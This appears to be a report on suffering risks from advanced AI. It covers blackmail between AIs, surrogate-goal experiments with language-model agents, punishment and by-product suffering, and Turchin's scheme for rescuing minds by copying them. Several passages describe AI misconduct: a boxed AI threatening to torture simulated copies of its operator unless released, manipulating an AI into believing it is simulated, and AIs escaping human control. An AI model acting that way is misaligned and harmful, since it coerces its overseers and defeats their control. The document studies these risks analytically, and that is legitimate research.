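Threats give an AI a reason to cause suffering even if it isn't cruel. Suppose a benevolent AI controls resources that a rival AI wants. The rival announces that it will run a billion simulated minds in agony unless the benevolent AI hands over the resources. If the benevolent AI refuses, the rival may carry out the threat so that others will believe its next threat.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might mistreat minds, or threaten to, in order to blackmail others. The threat works only against someone who cares about the victims. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would ignore it, so the simulated minds are in danger because a powerful agent wants to protect them.

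The last step, carrying out a threat after a refusal, is doubtful because it uses up resources without producing the concession. Both AIs would have done better to settle. DiGiovanni agrees that they would have a strong incentive to avoid this outcome, but he expects the familiar causes of conflict between rational people to apply to AIs too. His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Each commits before it can check what the other has done, so they end up with binding demands for 120% of the resource. This can happen without malice if both commit too quickly. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would make that mistake.

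### Giving threats a harmless target

In unpublished work in 2016, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to make failed threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann named the idea in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently had a similar idea.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman called Alice who might receive death threats. She gives herself a *surrogate goal* by making herself care intensely about preventing something harmless, the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice will give in as often as before, so he loses nothing by switching. But if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her. Humans can't easily rewrite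 their own desires like this, but an AI's designers might be able to give it a surrogate goal from the beginning.

The method leaves the extortion itself untouched. If Alice gives in to nine threats out of ten, she still pays nine times, and the benefit comes entirely from the tenth case. Even that benefit depends on several conditions:

- Alice must not waste effort on spheres when nobody is threatening her. The sphere therefore has to be something that almost never occurs, or she has to care about it only when someone makes a threat.
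- The extortionist must not gain by threatening her life and the sphere together. Baumann suggests that she should mind larger spheres more, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can make a bigger sphere.
- Threatening the sphere must be about as attractive as threatening her life. If it is much less attractive, the extortionist has no reason to switch, and if it is much more attractive, she invites extra threats.
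- The extortionist must believe that she really cares about the sphere.

Some of these conditions conflict. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what others value largely by watching what they do. Alice spends every day avoiding death and never does anything about spheres, so an observer has good evidence that she cares about staying alive and none that she cares about spheres. She could prove her sincerity by spending resources on preventing spheres, but that is the waste she wanted to avoid. An AI whose goals outsiders could inspect directly would not have this problem. Baumann also raises the problem of private information. The extortionist may know that platinum is unusually expensive for him, in which case he will keep threatening Alice's life whatever she has arranged.

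Yudkowsky objected that the new goal would not be stable. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from threats about it, either by adopting another surrogate goal or by dropping the first. Baumann thinks she could prevent this by committing not to change her goals again, though he admits it is not obvious how to build such a commitment into an AI.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first experiments. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model acting for a user. In a typical one, a competitor says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless the user leaves the market. In the surrogate version, she threatens to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally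 often.

Researchers tried three ways to make a model respond to a harmless surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary one: explaining the idea to it, training it on examples, and using a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a fresh copy of the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat. Another fresh copy then responds to the rewritten version without learning that the original threat was harmless. Training produced the intended behaviour most reliably, the three-step procedure did nearly as well, and explanation alone did much worse. The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for training.

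The experiment used old models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in to a threat or refuse. GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiment also tested only the side that receives threats, so it gives no evidence that a real extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it, which is the harder part.

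Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni's other main example is an agreement that, if negotiation fails, the parties will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting one. This would reduce suffering only if the simulated soldiers and civilians could not feel anything.

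DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt such arrangements without being told to, but worries that people or early AIs could accidentally rule them out first. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could never adopt one. Protection from the worst outcome may also encourage an AI to demand more, as insurance can encourage carelessness. Other AIs would then have a reason to refuse the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to continue this work in 2027.

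### Punishment

Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. DiGiovanni thinks this belief has been too common in history to be an accident, and that hostility toward outsiders strengthens it. A ruler who held it could order an AI to punish criminals or dissidents without limit, and an AI might learn it from human writing or from training that rewarded retaliation. Sotala and Gloor mention an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a killer spends thousands of years in solitary confinement listening to the same Christmas song. Death would not end such a punishment, so the desire for retribution is one of the few motives that could lead someone to recreate a particular dead person.

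Most people who believe in punishment also believe it should fit the crime, and it is hard to see what finite crime could deserve endless pain. But belief in eternal punishment is old and widespread, so this is only partly reassuring. Punishment meant to deter, like a threat, has to frighten people beforehand. Inflicting it afterwards uses resources and cannot change what they did. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who knew it might exist and failed to help build it, depends on the AI punishing them anyway.

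The limited number of victims is also a difficulty. A punisher who sentenced every person alive to an ordinary lifetime of pain would cause unprecedented suffering, but only to about eight billion people. To far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, the punisher would have to make the sentences enormously longer or run many copies of each prisoner.

### Suffering as a by-product

An AI with no ill will toward anyone might still run simulations full of suffering in order to learn something. DiGiovanni suggests that an advanced civilization would want to predict how other civilizations were likely to behave, so that it could avoid dangerous encounters. It might simulate the evolution of intelligent life many times. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain minds, they would include long ages of hunger, disease and predation, and the operator would not step in because that would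 spoil the results. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm to conscious minds inside a computation. In his example, a superintelligence simulates people to study human psychology and deletes them afterwards. A benevolent AI that re-ran history to recover the dead would risk doing similar harm.

This argument depends on the simulations being detailed enough to feel anything. A superintelligence might get the answers it wanted from coarse models of people, just as weather forecasters make predictions without modeling every molecule of air. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs to have experiences, so it is unclear whether useful simulations would have that much.

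Simulated workers are the other source of by-product suffering. Pain helps animals avoid harm, and an AI designing workers might use it if it were the most efficient way to control them. Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might also have little happiness to make up for it. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build abilities over time. An AI that assigned every task itself might have much use for fear but little for play. Bostrom similarly points out that anxious minds could be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy, though this depends on happy workers being good for business.

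Even an AI that cares about some suffering might build such a workforce. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that cares only about humans, not its own workers, and another that wants the greatest total happiness and is in a hurry. Bostrom has estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that settling space is delayed. An AI that took this figure literally might use suffering workers now because designing contented ones would take too long.

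One reply, which Sotala and Gloor attribute to West (2017), is that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because it is a cheap way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. If causing suffering is usually an inefficient way to get things done, a superintelligence should find better methods. West admits that convenience could still lead people to fill computer games with conscious characters, which players would kill by the thousand.

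Factory farming shows how far indifference can go. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, the number of land animals killed for meat grew from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, a period of rapid technical progress. Of all the proposed causes, by-product suffering has the best historical support, and it needs only minds that can suffer and an owner who doesn't much care. The comparison with farming is imperfect because farmers have to use animals that already feel pain, while an AI could design workers that don't. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from simulated labour is unlikely if designing such workers turns out to be very easy, but nobody yet knows whether it will be.

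### When the AI shares our values

Factory farming also implies that an AI with ordinary human values might not be safe. Leighton and Veldran (2026) make this their main argument in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*. They think policymakers have largely overlooked large-scale suffering from AI, and they divide its sources into human misuse, AIs that escape control with the wrong values, and AIs that escape control with values like those of present-day society. An AI of the last kind might expand factory farming, create suffering digital minds as a by-product, or make today's moral mistakes permanent.

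They urge governments and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. Much of their list concerns ordinary harms, such as unemployment and addictive products, which are serious but not s-risks in Sotala and Gloor's sense. An AI that obeys a dictator is under human control, so their call for human control also conflicts with the concern about malevolent rulers, unless "responsible" is meant to exclude them.

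### How likely any of this is

Specialists who discuss the likelihood of s-risks often compare them with human extinction instead of giving a percentage. Sotala and Gloor consider the two comparably likely. DiGiovanni thinks the *worst* s-risks are much less likely than extinction. These claims are compatible because Sotala and Gloor's category includes vast numbers of unhappy workers as well as deliberate torture.

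Deliberate mass torture has the most sceptics. DiGiovanni, who takes the danger seriously, calls the creation of suffering an unlikely goal for any given agent. He also cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) for general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable, namely that there is no direct evidence of them and that most intelligent agents have an incentive to shape the future around other goals. Sotala and Gloor report Carl Shulman's reason for doubting that suffering would outweigh happiness overall. If an advanced civilization could produce intense pleasure with the same resources as intense pain, even a slight preference for kindness would lead it to make more pleasure. His argument does not rule out the future Sotala and Gloor describe, which is mostly happy but contains an astronomical number of sufferers.

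The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that s-risks have many independent causes, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any one alone. The arithmetic is correct. Five independent routes with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of about 4.9%. But each route is a chain of steps, and if four steps each have a 30% chance, the chance that all four happen is only 0.8%.

The routes are also less independent for simulated minds than for s-risks in general, because they all require digital minds to be possible. A proof that digital minds are impossible would rule out every scenario with simulated victims, though the Center for Reducing Suffering says it would not affect the dangers of factory farming and political oppression.

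Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely each step is, so a precise overall probability would mean little. The case for suffering as a by-product is stronger than the case for deliberate torture. Reconstructing particular dead people to hurt them requires even more assumptions.

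## How a benevolent AI would rescue minds by copying them

In Turchin's proposal, a benevolent AI can rescue a victim without contacting the captor. It only has to run painless continuations of the victim on its own computers, as in the example of the woman and her 1,000 copies.

The argument starts from *indexical uncertainty*, not knowing which of several identical copies one is. Suppose someone makes 100 copies of a man and shuts each in a box. Ninety-nine boxes are red on the outside and one is green, but they all look the same from inside. Turchin thinks each copy should be 99% confident that his box is red. This follows from the *self-sampling assumption*, under which a person should reason as if he were a random member of the group of observers he might be. Turchin extends the rule to the future, so a person about to have several successors should divide her expectations among them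 in proportion to their number.

### The procedure step by step

Turchin writes S(t) for the moment, at time t, in which a person S is suffering. Two kinds of moment could come next. In S(t+1), the hostile AI's continuation, the pain goes on. In S'(t+1), written with a prime, she remembers S(t) but the pain has stopped or greatly eased. The procedure has eight steps:

1. S(t) suffers in a hostile AI's simulation, somewhere the benevolent AI cannot reach.
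2. The benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of S'(t+1).
3. S(t) now has 1,001 possible successors, one of them with the captor. She should expect to continue in the benevolent AI's simulation with probability 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.
4. The benevolent AI runs the following moment, S'(t+2), for each copy, and what is left of the pain fades.
5. Each copy gets a life of her own, in which she becomes happier and happier.
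6. The benevolent AI merges some of these lives to save computation.
7. The hostile AI creates S(t+1), and the suffering continues there.
8. The benevolent AI repeats the procedure for S(t+1).

Turchin's paper gives the probability in step 3 as "0.999%", which is a misprint. The pain fades gradually in step 4 because Turchin thinks a person's identity depends on an unbroken chain of similar moments. Ordinary human pain could stop at once and leave only a memory, but that memory might be traumatic, so the AI would soften it too.

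He also gives an everyday example. A woman is dying of cancer at 12:00:00, and at 12:00:01 an AI creates 1,000 copies of her, each of whom hears that she is cured. In a large enough multiverse, some version of her would hear this news even without the AI, but such versions would be a tiny share of her possible futures. The AI makes them the great majority.

The steps follow a logical order that need not match clock time. Because only memory has to link one moment to the next, the benevolent AI could run S'(t+1) a billion years after S(t). He hopes this would let the AI reach people whose suffering is already in the past.

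### Why Turchin changed the 2018 version

In the version Turchin posted in September 2018, the benevolent AI copied S(t) itself, creating 1,000 more instances of the woman in agony, and then let their pain fade. No instance could tell which machine she was in, so the victim could reason that she was almost certainly in the rescuer's machine already. Critics objected that this multiplied the moments of agony a thousandfold. A benevolent AI would also create all these victims even if no hostile AI existed. Turchin agreed and moved the copying one moment later, so that the new minds begin after the pain has stopped.

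The repair makes the argument depend on a stronger assumption. In the 2018 version, 1,001 women did not know where they were, just like the men in the boxes. In the later version, there may be only one woman in pain, and she may know that a captor is holding her. She can be uncertain only about which of her successors she will become, and philosophers dispute whether that question has an answer. It is also disputed whether creating people who remember torture adds to the harm.

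Turchin also considers copying an earlier moment. If the benevolent AI created 1,000 painless successors to S(t−1), the moment before the pain begins, the person would be unlikely to enter the pain at all. This might protect someone who is about to suffer a disaster, but it does little for a victim who has suffered for years, because her previous moment was painful too.

### How quickly the odds improve

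If the benevolent AI makes N copies at each step, the victim has N + 1 successors, one of whom is still with the captor. Her chance of remaining in the original timeline after k steps is therefore (1/(N + 1))^k.

| Copies per step | Steps | Chance of still being with the captor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,331 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 2 | About 1 in a million |

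Adding up these chances over all future steps, she should expect 1/N further painful moments. That is one moment with one copy per step, and a thousandth of a moment with 1,000 copies.

Turchin infers that 1,000 copies may be unnecessary, since one copy per step brings the odds of still being the captive down to 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. But this figure comes from multiplying the chances at each step. If we count people instead, there are ten rescued women and one still in pain after ten steps, so the captive is one in 11. For the count to match, the AI would have to double the number of rescued women at every step, which would leave it with 1,023 of them to run. Making one copy per step works only if a person's expectations divide anew at each moment, regardless of how many copies exist in total.

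The workload is enormous in any case. If a moment lasts one second, a day of torture contains 86,400 of them, and 1,000 copies of each would come to more than 86 million lives. Turchin suggests several ways to reduce it. The AI could ignore pain that people ordinarily bear, such as childbirth, and rescue only those in pain so severe and apparently endless that they could rationally prefer death. If a person can stand the pain for two seconds, the AI needs to copy only every other moment. Merging the copies after they have recovered would reduce the workload further.

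### Reaching victims nobody can identify

The benevolent AI has no way of knowing what S(t) is like, although the procedure has so far assumed that it does. The victim may be in another universe, and no record of her mind can cross from there. The AI therefore has to apply the procedure to every mind that might be suffering.

Turchin takes his method for copying minds from Paul Almond, who in 2006 imagined a technician losing the file that contains someone's brain scan. The technician fills an empty file with ones and zeros from a device that produces them by quantum chance. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, every possible sequence comes up in some branch, so in one of them the technician has restored the file exactly. This is a *random mind generator*, and it needs no information about the person.

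In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin explains the defects of generating minds at random with a toy case in which a name stands for a whole mind. Bob wants to bring back his dead friend John Smith but remembers only that the surname began with S. His generator picks characters at random and produces "jYY2№@11". Across all the branches, fewer than one result in 10^30 is "John Smith". For a real mind, Turchin puts the chance of an exact match at 1 in 2^(10^15), a number with about 300 trillion digits.

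John is left with almost no share of reality, and Bob with gibberish. There are also many near misses, such as "Smiht" and "Misth". With minds, these would be damaged people, and they would far outnumber the exact copies, so a careless generator could itself cause suffering on a vast scale. Some errors must be harmless, since one wrong bit in a brain-sized file would presumably make no noticeable difference, but nobody knows how many errors a mind could tolerate.

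Turchin's first fix is to start from a general model of the human mind, something like an untrained neural network in which any settings produce a more or less normal person. In the toy case, Bob now draws from a list of human names, which raises John's share to about one in 10^10, though the name he gets is "Maria Stuart". Bob then recalls that the surname was either Smith or Simpson, so he needs only a quantum coin to choose between them, and John's share rises to one half.

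Another problem, raised by a commenter called MakoYass, is that people's traits come from the lives they have led. A generator that set each trait separately would therefore mostly create people with contradictory memories and skills they had never practised. Turchin responds by putting the randomness into a simulated life instead of a finished mind, so the coin decides John's surname at birth and he grows up with it.

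### Running human history again

To do this for everybody, an AI would have to simulate the human past. In Turchin's *resurrection simulation*, the AI begins by collecting whatever evidence survives, including archives, videos, brain scans, and DNA from graves, old furniture and soil. It then simulates history from known starting conditions and steers it toward known results, such as Homer composing the *Iliad*. When a simulated person dies, the AI records the state of their mind. Afterwards, it wakes them in a second simulation that at first resembles the afterlife they expected, and it gradually teaches them where they are.

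Turchin thinks that simulating everyone would be more efficient than simulating one person. To simulate one person, the AI would also have to model the hundreds or thousands of other people in that person's life, then discard most of that work. The AI could also learn about many minds from one fact. If a town had a tower, for example, everyone who lived there knew about it, and somebody built it. He expects the project to need computing power more than extraordinary intelligence, and thinks a civilization using all the energy of its star could manage it.

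The AI would have less evidence about people who lived longer ago. Nobody may ever know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, and most people who lived before writing have left no individual trace. The AI would fill these gaps with quantum-random data. A Stone Age hunter would have a tribe, a language and experience of hunting mammoths, like others of his time, but whatever made him different from them would be random. Turchin also proposes that the simulation skip unbearable pain, which would make it somewhat less accurate, and replace people who had refused to be resurrected with background characters.

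A simulation of history would produce people as they were in their ordinary lives. It might not produce the successor of someone a hostile AI has held for 1,000 years, because no ordinary human life would give a mind her memories. To rescue her, the benevolent AI would have to account for every mind a captor might have turned her into. Turchin leaves open whether this would require modelling every possible hostile AI or only their possible victims.

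### Dividing the work among universes

Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* gives Tipler's upper limit on the number of possible humans as 10^(10^70), far more than all the computers that could fit in the visible universe could run. Turchin therefore divides the work among AIs in many universes.

Bob's coin toss shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose he gets John Simpson, a man who never lived in his universe. If every possible universe exists, one of them is exactly like Bob's except that the dead friend was called Simpson, and the Bob there tosses a coin too.

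| Universe | Friend who died | Share in which the coin gives Smith | Share in which it gives Simpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's | John Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other Bob's | John Simpson | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both together | One of each | 1 | 1 |

Each Bob gets his own friend back only half the time, but neither John has lost anything, because each is restored once on average across the two universes. More generally, if n different people fit the surviving evidence equally well, each of the n universes has a 1/n chance of restoring any given one of them, including its own dead person. Each person is therefore restored n × 1/n = 1 time on average.

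The total is preserved only if the coin has the right bias. Suppose Smith was the dead friend in 90% of the universes that fit Bob's memories. A fair coin would reduce Smith's share from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise Simpson's from 0.1 to 0.5. To set the right odds for a whole mind, the AI would need to know how often every kind of person has really lived. A commenter on Turchin's 2018 post, *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, suspected that the generator would mostly produce life histories that almost never happen. Turchin answered mainly that the computing would be feasible, which does not address the objection. Simulating whole lives should make the results more realistic, but it guarantees the right proportions only if the simulated histories turn out as real ones do.

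Bob may also feel cheated. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish *immortality for others*, where the new person satisfies everyone who knew the old one, from *immortality for oneself*. They point out that a parent wants her own child back and would not accept a lookalike. Under the scheme, she gets a child who matches everything she remembers, but her own child probably wakes up in a universe she will never see.

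The cryonics advocate R. Michael Perry makes a very similar proposal in *Restoration without Rediscovery*, but he would not regard the new child as a substitute. If all evidence of the difference is gone, the two Bobs are exact copies, and Perry thinks there is no fact about which universe either came from. On his view, a Bob who gets the name Simpson has recovered a real piece of the past. But if someone later found a gravestone that said Smith, it would overrule the guess, and Perry would treat Simpson as a visitor from a parallel timeline. He adds that guesses about people who knew each other must agree, and that the parallel worlds may not exist.

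### Cooperating without communication

Bob cannot ask the other Bob to toss a coin, or check that he has. Turchin therefore relies on *acausal cooperation*, in which agents who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what similar agents will do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without talking to the others, whether to take $5 or to give every other player $2. Taking the money leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do. But if all 20 take it, they get $5 each, and if all 20 give, they get $38 each. Because they think alike, a player who decides to give has reason to expect the others to give as well.

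Standard game theory still recommends taking the $5, since one player's choice does not cause another's. If Oesterheld is right to reject this advice, the case for giving depends on how closely the players' decisions match. For two players, he shows that giving pays when

benefit to the other player > benefit of keeping ÷ (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

P(C|C) is the probability that the other player cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) is the probability that they cooperate if I don't. If the other player makes the same choice as me 80% of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A gift must then be worth more than five-thirds of what I give up. In the case of resurrection, the less alike the participants are, the less they must give up to create a mind, compared with what a lost friend's return is worth.

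Bob could defect by creating nobody and leaving his friend's return to the other Bobs. Turchin answers that if participants know the rate of defection, those with more resources can make up the shortfall. If half of them defected, the others would need to create two minds each on average, and if 90% defected, ten each. Oesterheld argues more generally that an agent whose decisions match those of others cannot expect to gain by defecting, because its decision to defect is evidence that they are defecting too. By this argument, Bob has no reason to worry about people who think quite differently from him, but he also can't count on their help.

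Benevolent AIs should find it easier to cooperate than Bob does, because he wants one particular man back and needs strangers' help. An AI that cares about minds in every universe has its own reason to help whoever its generator produces, so it has little motive to defect. To avoid duplicating one another's work, the AIs in Turchin's proposal each choose their tasks at random. If they used ordinary chance and made as many attempts as there were tasks, about 37% of the tasks would remain undone. With ten times as many attempts, about 0.005% would. Turchin thinks that quantum chance would leave no such gaps if many worlds is true, because every result would then occur in exactly its share of the branches.

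### Why rescue and resurrection use the same method

To be rescued, a girl who burned to death decades ago and a captive of a hostile AI both need a next moment in which they remember the last one but are free of its pain. An AI that generated such moments for every possible person would rescue them both. Turchin concludes that there will be "just one technology" for curing past suffering and raising the dead. He would also apply it to animals, including dinosaurs.

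The two tasks require different numbers of copies. The captive will have another successor in the captor's machine, so the rescuer's copies have to outnumber it. A dying person has few or no other successors, so one copy might be enough. Turchin argues that repeated copying removes this difference. If the AI resurrects a person from every second of her life, with one copy each time, then after ten seconds of agony she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being in the original timeline. This is the same multiplication as before, so it has the same problem with counting.

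The claim that one copy is enough to rescue the dead also depends on ignoring the futures in which they stay dead. Papineau rejects this step in the debate on quantum immortality, and people who accept many worlds disagree about it. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the physicist Max Tegmark thinks that people should expect to find themselves in a branch where they survive, while Sean Carroll and David Wallace agree with Papineau.

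### The premises

The scheme needs simulated minds to have experiences, and it needs their experiences to count as much as those of people with biological brains. It also depends on five further premises:

1. There is a multiverse that contains every possible person. It need not be the quantum one, since an infinite universe would also do. Without a multiverse, Bob would get someone who fits his memories, but John would probably not come back. There would also be no victims in other universes to rescue.
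2. Superintelligence is possible, and some superintelligences will have stable, benevolent goals and want to do this work. Turchin admits that it could take almost all the resources of a visible universe, which an AI might prefer to spend on creating new and happier people.
3. A sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person, with no physical continuity needed. If this is false, the rescue fails, but no hostile AI could bring back the dead to torment them either. Perry, in *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, thinks no experiment could ever settle the question, and recommends accepting survival through a copy.
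4. A person's chance of finding herself in a given situation depends on how many copies of her are in it. Turchin is not certain of this. He suggests that a mind whose computer uses more energy might count for more, and he leaves it to a superintelligence to work out the right measure.
5. Hostile AIs are very rare, and the benevolent ones know it. Turchin supposes that benevolent AIs have a million times more computing power, because he thinks hostile ones arise only from unlikely mistakes, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus in an AI's goals. Cruel owners could produce them without any such mistake. His evidence is that most people are not in agony now, as they would be if hostile AIs controlled nearly all minds. By his own account, this rules out a multiverse in which 99% of observers are in hell but not one in which 50% are, so it comes nowhere near supporting a ratio of a million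 to one.

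## How a hostile AI could use the same procedure

A hostile AI could build the same random mind generator that a rescuer would use. In Turchin's description, a program checks whether each random file describes a mind, for example by treating the data as the connection strengths of a neural network. The AI then studies the mind and creates the conditions that mind would find most unpleasant. As with the rescuer's generator, each possible mind would get only a tiny share of reality, but the AI could increase that share by filling the visible universe with such generators.

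A hostile AI could also use copying to take minds out of good conditions. It could make many copies of a contented woman, each of which remembers being content a moment ago and is now in agony. If a rescuer's copies give a victim a reason to expect relief, these copies give the woman an equally good reason to expect pain.

| Component | In a rescue | In a capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random mind generator | Produces minds that may be suffering somewhere | Produces minds to torment |
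| Copies of the next moment | Have to outnumber the captors' copies | Have to outnumber the rescuers' copies |
| Merging of similar lives | Saves computing power | Saves computing power |
| Sharing of work among universes | By quantum chance | By quantum chance |
| Goal that decides how the next moment feels | Wellbeing | Suffering |

A hostile AI using this procedure would differ from a rescuer only in its goal. Even research into what a mind finds most unpleasant would help a rescuer, who needs to know what to avoid. A hostile AI that simply wants suffering has an easier job in one respect, because it can ignore the many damaged minds that random generation produces, while a rescuer has to prevent them. But one that wants a particular person needs as exact a copy as a rescuer does.

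Before Turchin proposed copying as a way to rescue people, others had considered how an AI could use it to threaten them. In one thought experiment, an AI locked in a laboratory tells its operator that it has made a million copies of him and will torture them all unless he lets it out. He cannot tell whether he is one of the copies, so he may release it to protect himself.

An AI could also be the target. The article *probable environment hacking* describes how a distant superintelligence could run so many copies of another AI that this AI concludes it is probably in a simulation. The targeted AI might then act to please whoever it believes is running the simulation. This works regardless of the distant superintelligence's goals, so captors could use it against rescuers. The article recommends that developers keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences unless the AI is meant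 to act with full autonomy. A rescuer could not take this precaution, because it has to predict what AIs in other universes are doing.

### Whether hostile AIs could cooperate

Turchin gives two reasons why captors would probably lose a contest over copies. They might be unable to cooperate, perhaps because they are evil for different reasons, or they might have millions of times less computing power than the benevolent AIs.

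Having different goals does not prevent acausal cooperation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats it as a bargain. Trade in his model depends on differences, since an agent who is certain that everyone else shares its goals has nobody to trade with. With two kinds of agent, a compromise benefits one of them if

chance that another agent is of the other kind × gain from its help > chance that it is of the same kind × cost of helping the other kind.

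Suppose there are two kinds of hostile AI, each a millionth as common as benevolent AIs. Their rarity reduces both sides of the inequality equally, so they could still gain by helping each other. They would gain less if one kind believed the other was much rarer than itself. In one of Treutlein's examples, the gains fall roughly with the square of that belief.

Treachery would not necessarily stop hostile AIs from cooperating. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes trades in which neither party has to trust the other, because each simulates the other and so knows that it will keep its side of the bargain. Treutlein finds that such coalitions can be unstable, because some members may do better by making a separate deal, but this is as much a problem for rescuers as for captors.

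Captors hardly need to cooperate. If two hostile AIs in different universes both make painful next moments for the same woman, their copies add up even if neither AI suspects that the other exists. Cooperation would mainly help them agree on a short list of victims. The contest therefore depends almost entirely on how much computing power each side has.

### Whether our comfort shows that hostile AIs are rare

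Turchin infers that hostile AIs are rare from the fact that most people alive today, whom he treats as typical observers, are not in agony. Even if they are typical, this is weak evidence for a ratio of a million to one.

Suppose someone starts out thinking two hypotheses equally likely: that half of all observers are in hell, and that one in a million is. She had a 50% chance of finding herself comfortable under the first hypothesis and was almost certain to under the second, so her comfort makes the second only twice as likely as the first. It barely helps her decide between one in a thousand and one in a million, because she would almost certainly be comfortable either way. Counting the other eight billion people on Earth adds little evidence, because if one person on the planet were in hell, the rest probably would be too.

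The same kind of reasoning can also lead to the prediction that we belong to a galaxy-wide civilization, which seems false. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum considers a universe large enough to contain such civilizations. He supposes that one civilization in ten is galaxy-wide, with a billion planets and 10 billion people on each. All but about one person in a hundred million would then belong to a galaxy-wide civilization. Olum concludes that either almost no civilizations grow large or something is wrong with the reasoning.

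Both possibilities are a problem for Turchin. If almost no civilizations grow large, few AIs, benevolent or hostile, will have the resources of a galaxy. If the reasoning is wrong, our comfort is not evidence that hostile AIs are rare. Turchin also expects benevolent AIs to create enormous numbers of happy people, so a typical observer should be in one of their paradises, but we are not.

*Too Early?*, a reply to Olum, points out that large civilizations take time to develop and become more common as the universe ages, so we may be living before most of them exist. That would remove the conflict, but our comfort would then be very weak evidence about hostile AIs that nobody has had time to build. Olum finds that counting past and future people as well makes the conflict worse, because expanding civilizations will contain an even larger share of everyone who ever lives.

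Turchin acknowledges another general objection, that people who ask how many observers are in agony are not a random sample, because someone in agony is unlikely to be asking. Olum rejects a similar argument for ignoring the members of large civilizations. He argues that physicists could learn nothing from failing to find a particle if they compared themselves only with civilizations that had not found it either. If he is right, our comfort is evidence about how many observers are in agony, but it favours one in a million over one in two by only a factor of two.

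### What a million to one would mean

Even if Turchin's ratio is correct, the rescue would not end the suffering. The calculation that follows is this report's own arithmetic, not Turchin's. Suppose that at every step the rescuers make b copies of each mind's next moment and the captors make e. The chance that the next moment is hostile is then

e / (b + e).

Where the person is now makes no difference, because both sides copy everyone, including people the other side already holds. Turchin assumes that captors never copy rescued people, so in his calculation the chance of still being with the captor shrinks at every step. If captors do copy them, that chance stays constant.

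With steps of one second, the results are:

| Benevolent copies for each hostile copy | Average wait between hostile seconds | Total hostile time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 6 months a year |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 8.8 hours a year |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 32 seconds a year |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 3 seconds a century |

At a million to one, the rescue would in practice end long captivity. Each mind would have two hostile seconds in a row about once every 32,000 years, and three in a row about once every 32 billion years. This would be an enormous improvement if pain is unbearable only when it lasts, as Turchin assumes. A commenter on the forum version of his proposal, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, objected that a tenth of a second of pain is a tenth as bad as a full second. On that view, the total suffering of anyone who lives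 forever is unlimited, whatever the ratio.

If Turchin is right that extreme pain has to fade gradually to preserve identity, captors might also have to introduce it gradually, which could give people some further protection. If it took three hostile steps to lead someone from contentment into pain worse than any human has felt, she would reach that pain about once in 32 billion years. Ordinary pain, such as a burn, can start at once, so this would not protect her from it.

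Dilution also does not defeat a captor that wants to cause as much suffering as possible. The rescuers' copies change what the victims should expect to experience, but the captor still produces just as many painful moments as it would without them.

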